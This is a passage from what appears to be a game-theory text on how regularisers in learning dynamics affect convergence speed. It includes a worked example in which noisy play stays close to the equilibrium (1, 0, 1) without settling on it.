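The regulariser also affects how fast play converges to a robust equilibrium. If linear constraints define the action sets, entropic regularisation with constant steps makes the distance from equilibrium shrink geometrically, like e^(−kt) after t rounds for some k > 0. Suppose a player has two actions, one of which always pays 1 less than the other. Without noise and with step size γ = 0.1, the odds of choosing the worse action fall by about a tenth each round. After 100 rounds from equal odds, its probability is about 0.00005. With the regulariser h(x) = −2√x for each probability x, the distance shrinks only like 1/t², while the quadratic regulariser reaches the equilibrium exactly after finitely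 many rounds.

On the line of three, when steps are constant, noise prevents play from converging to (1, 0, 1) because the end players' efforts are in the interior of their range, but play can still stay close. Suppose the players use the quadratic regulariser with γ = 0.01, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The middle player's score keeps falling, so that player settles on zero. Near 1, an end player's gradient is about −½(x − 1), which moves effort back toward 1 by 0.5 percent of the distance each round, while the noise adds a typical shock of 0.01. Effort therefore fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and smaller steps reduce the fluctuation. Failing the strict test is a weak reason to discard (1, 0, 1) as a prediction, since players may spend most of their time near it without ever settling there.
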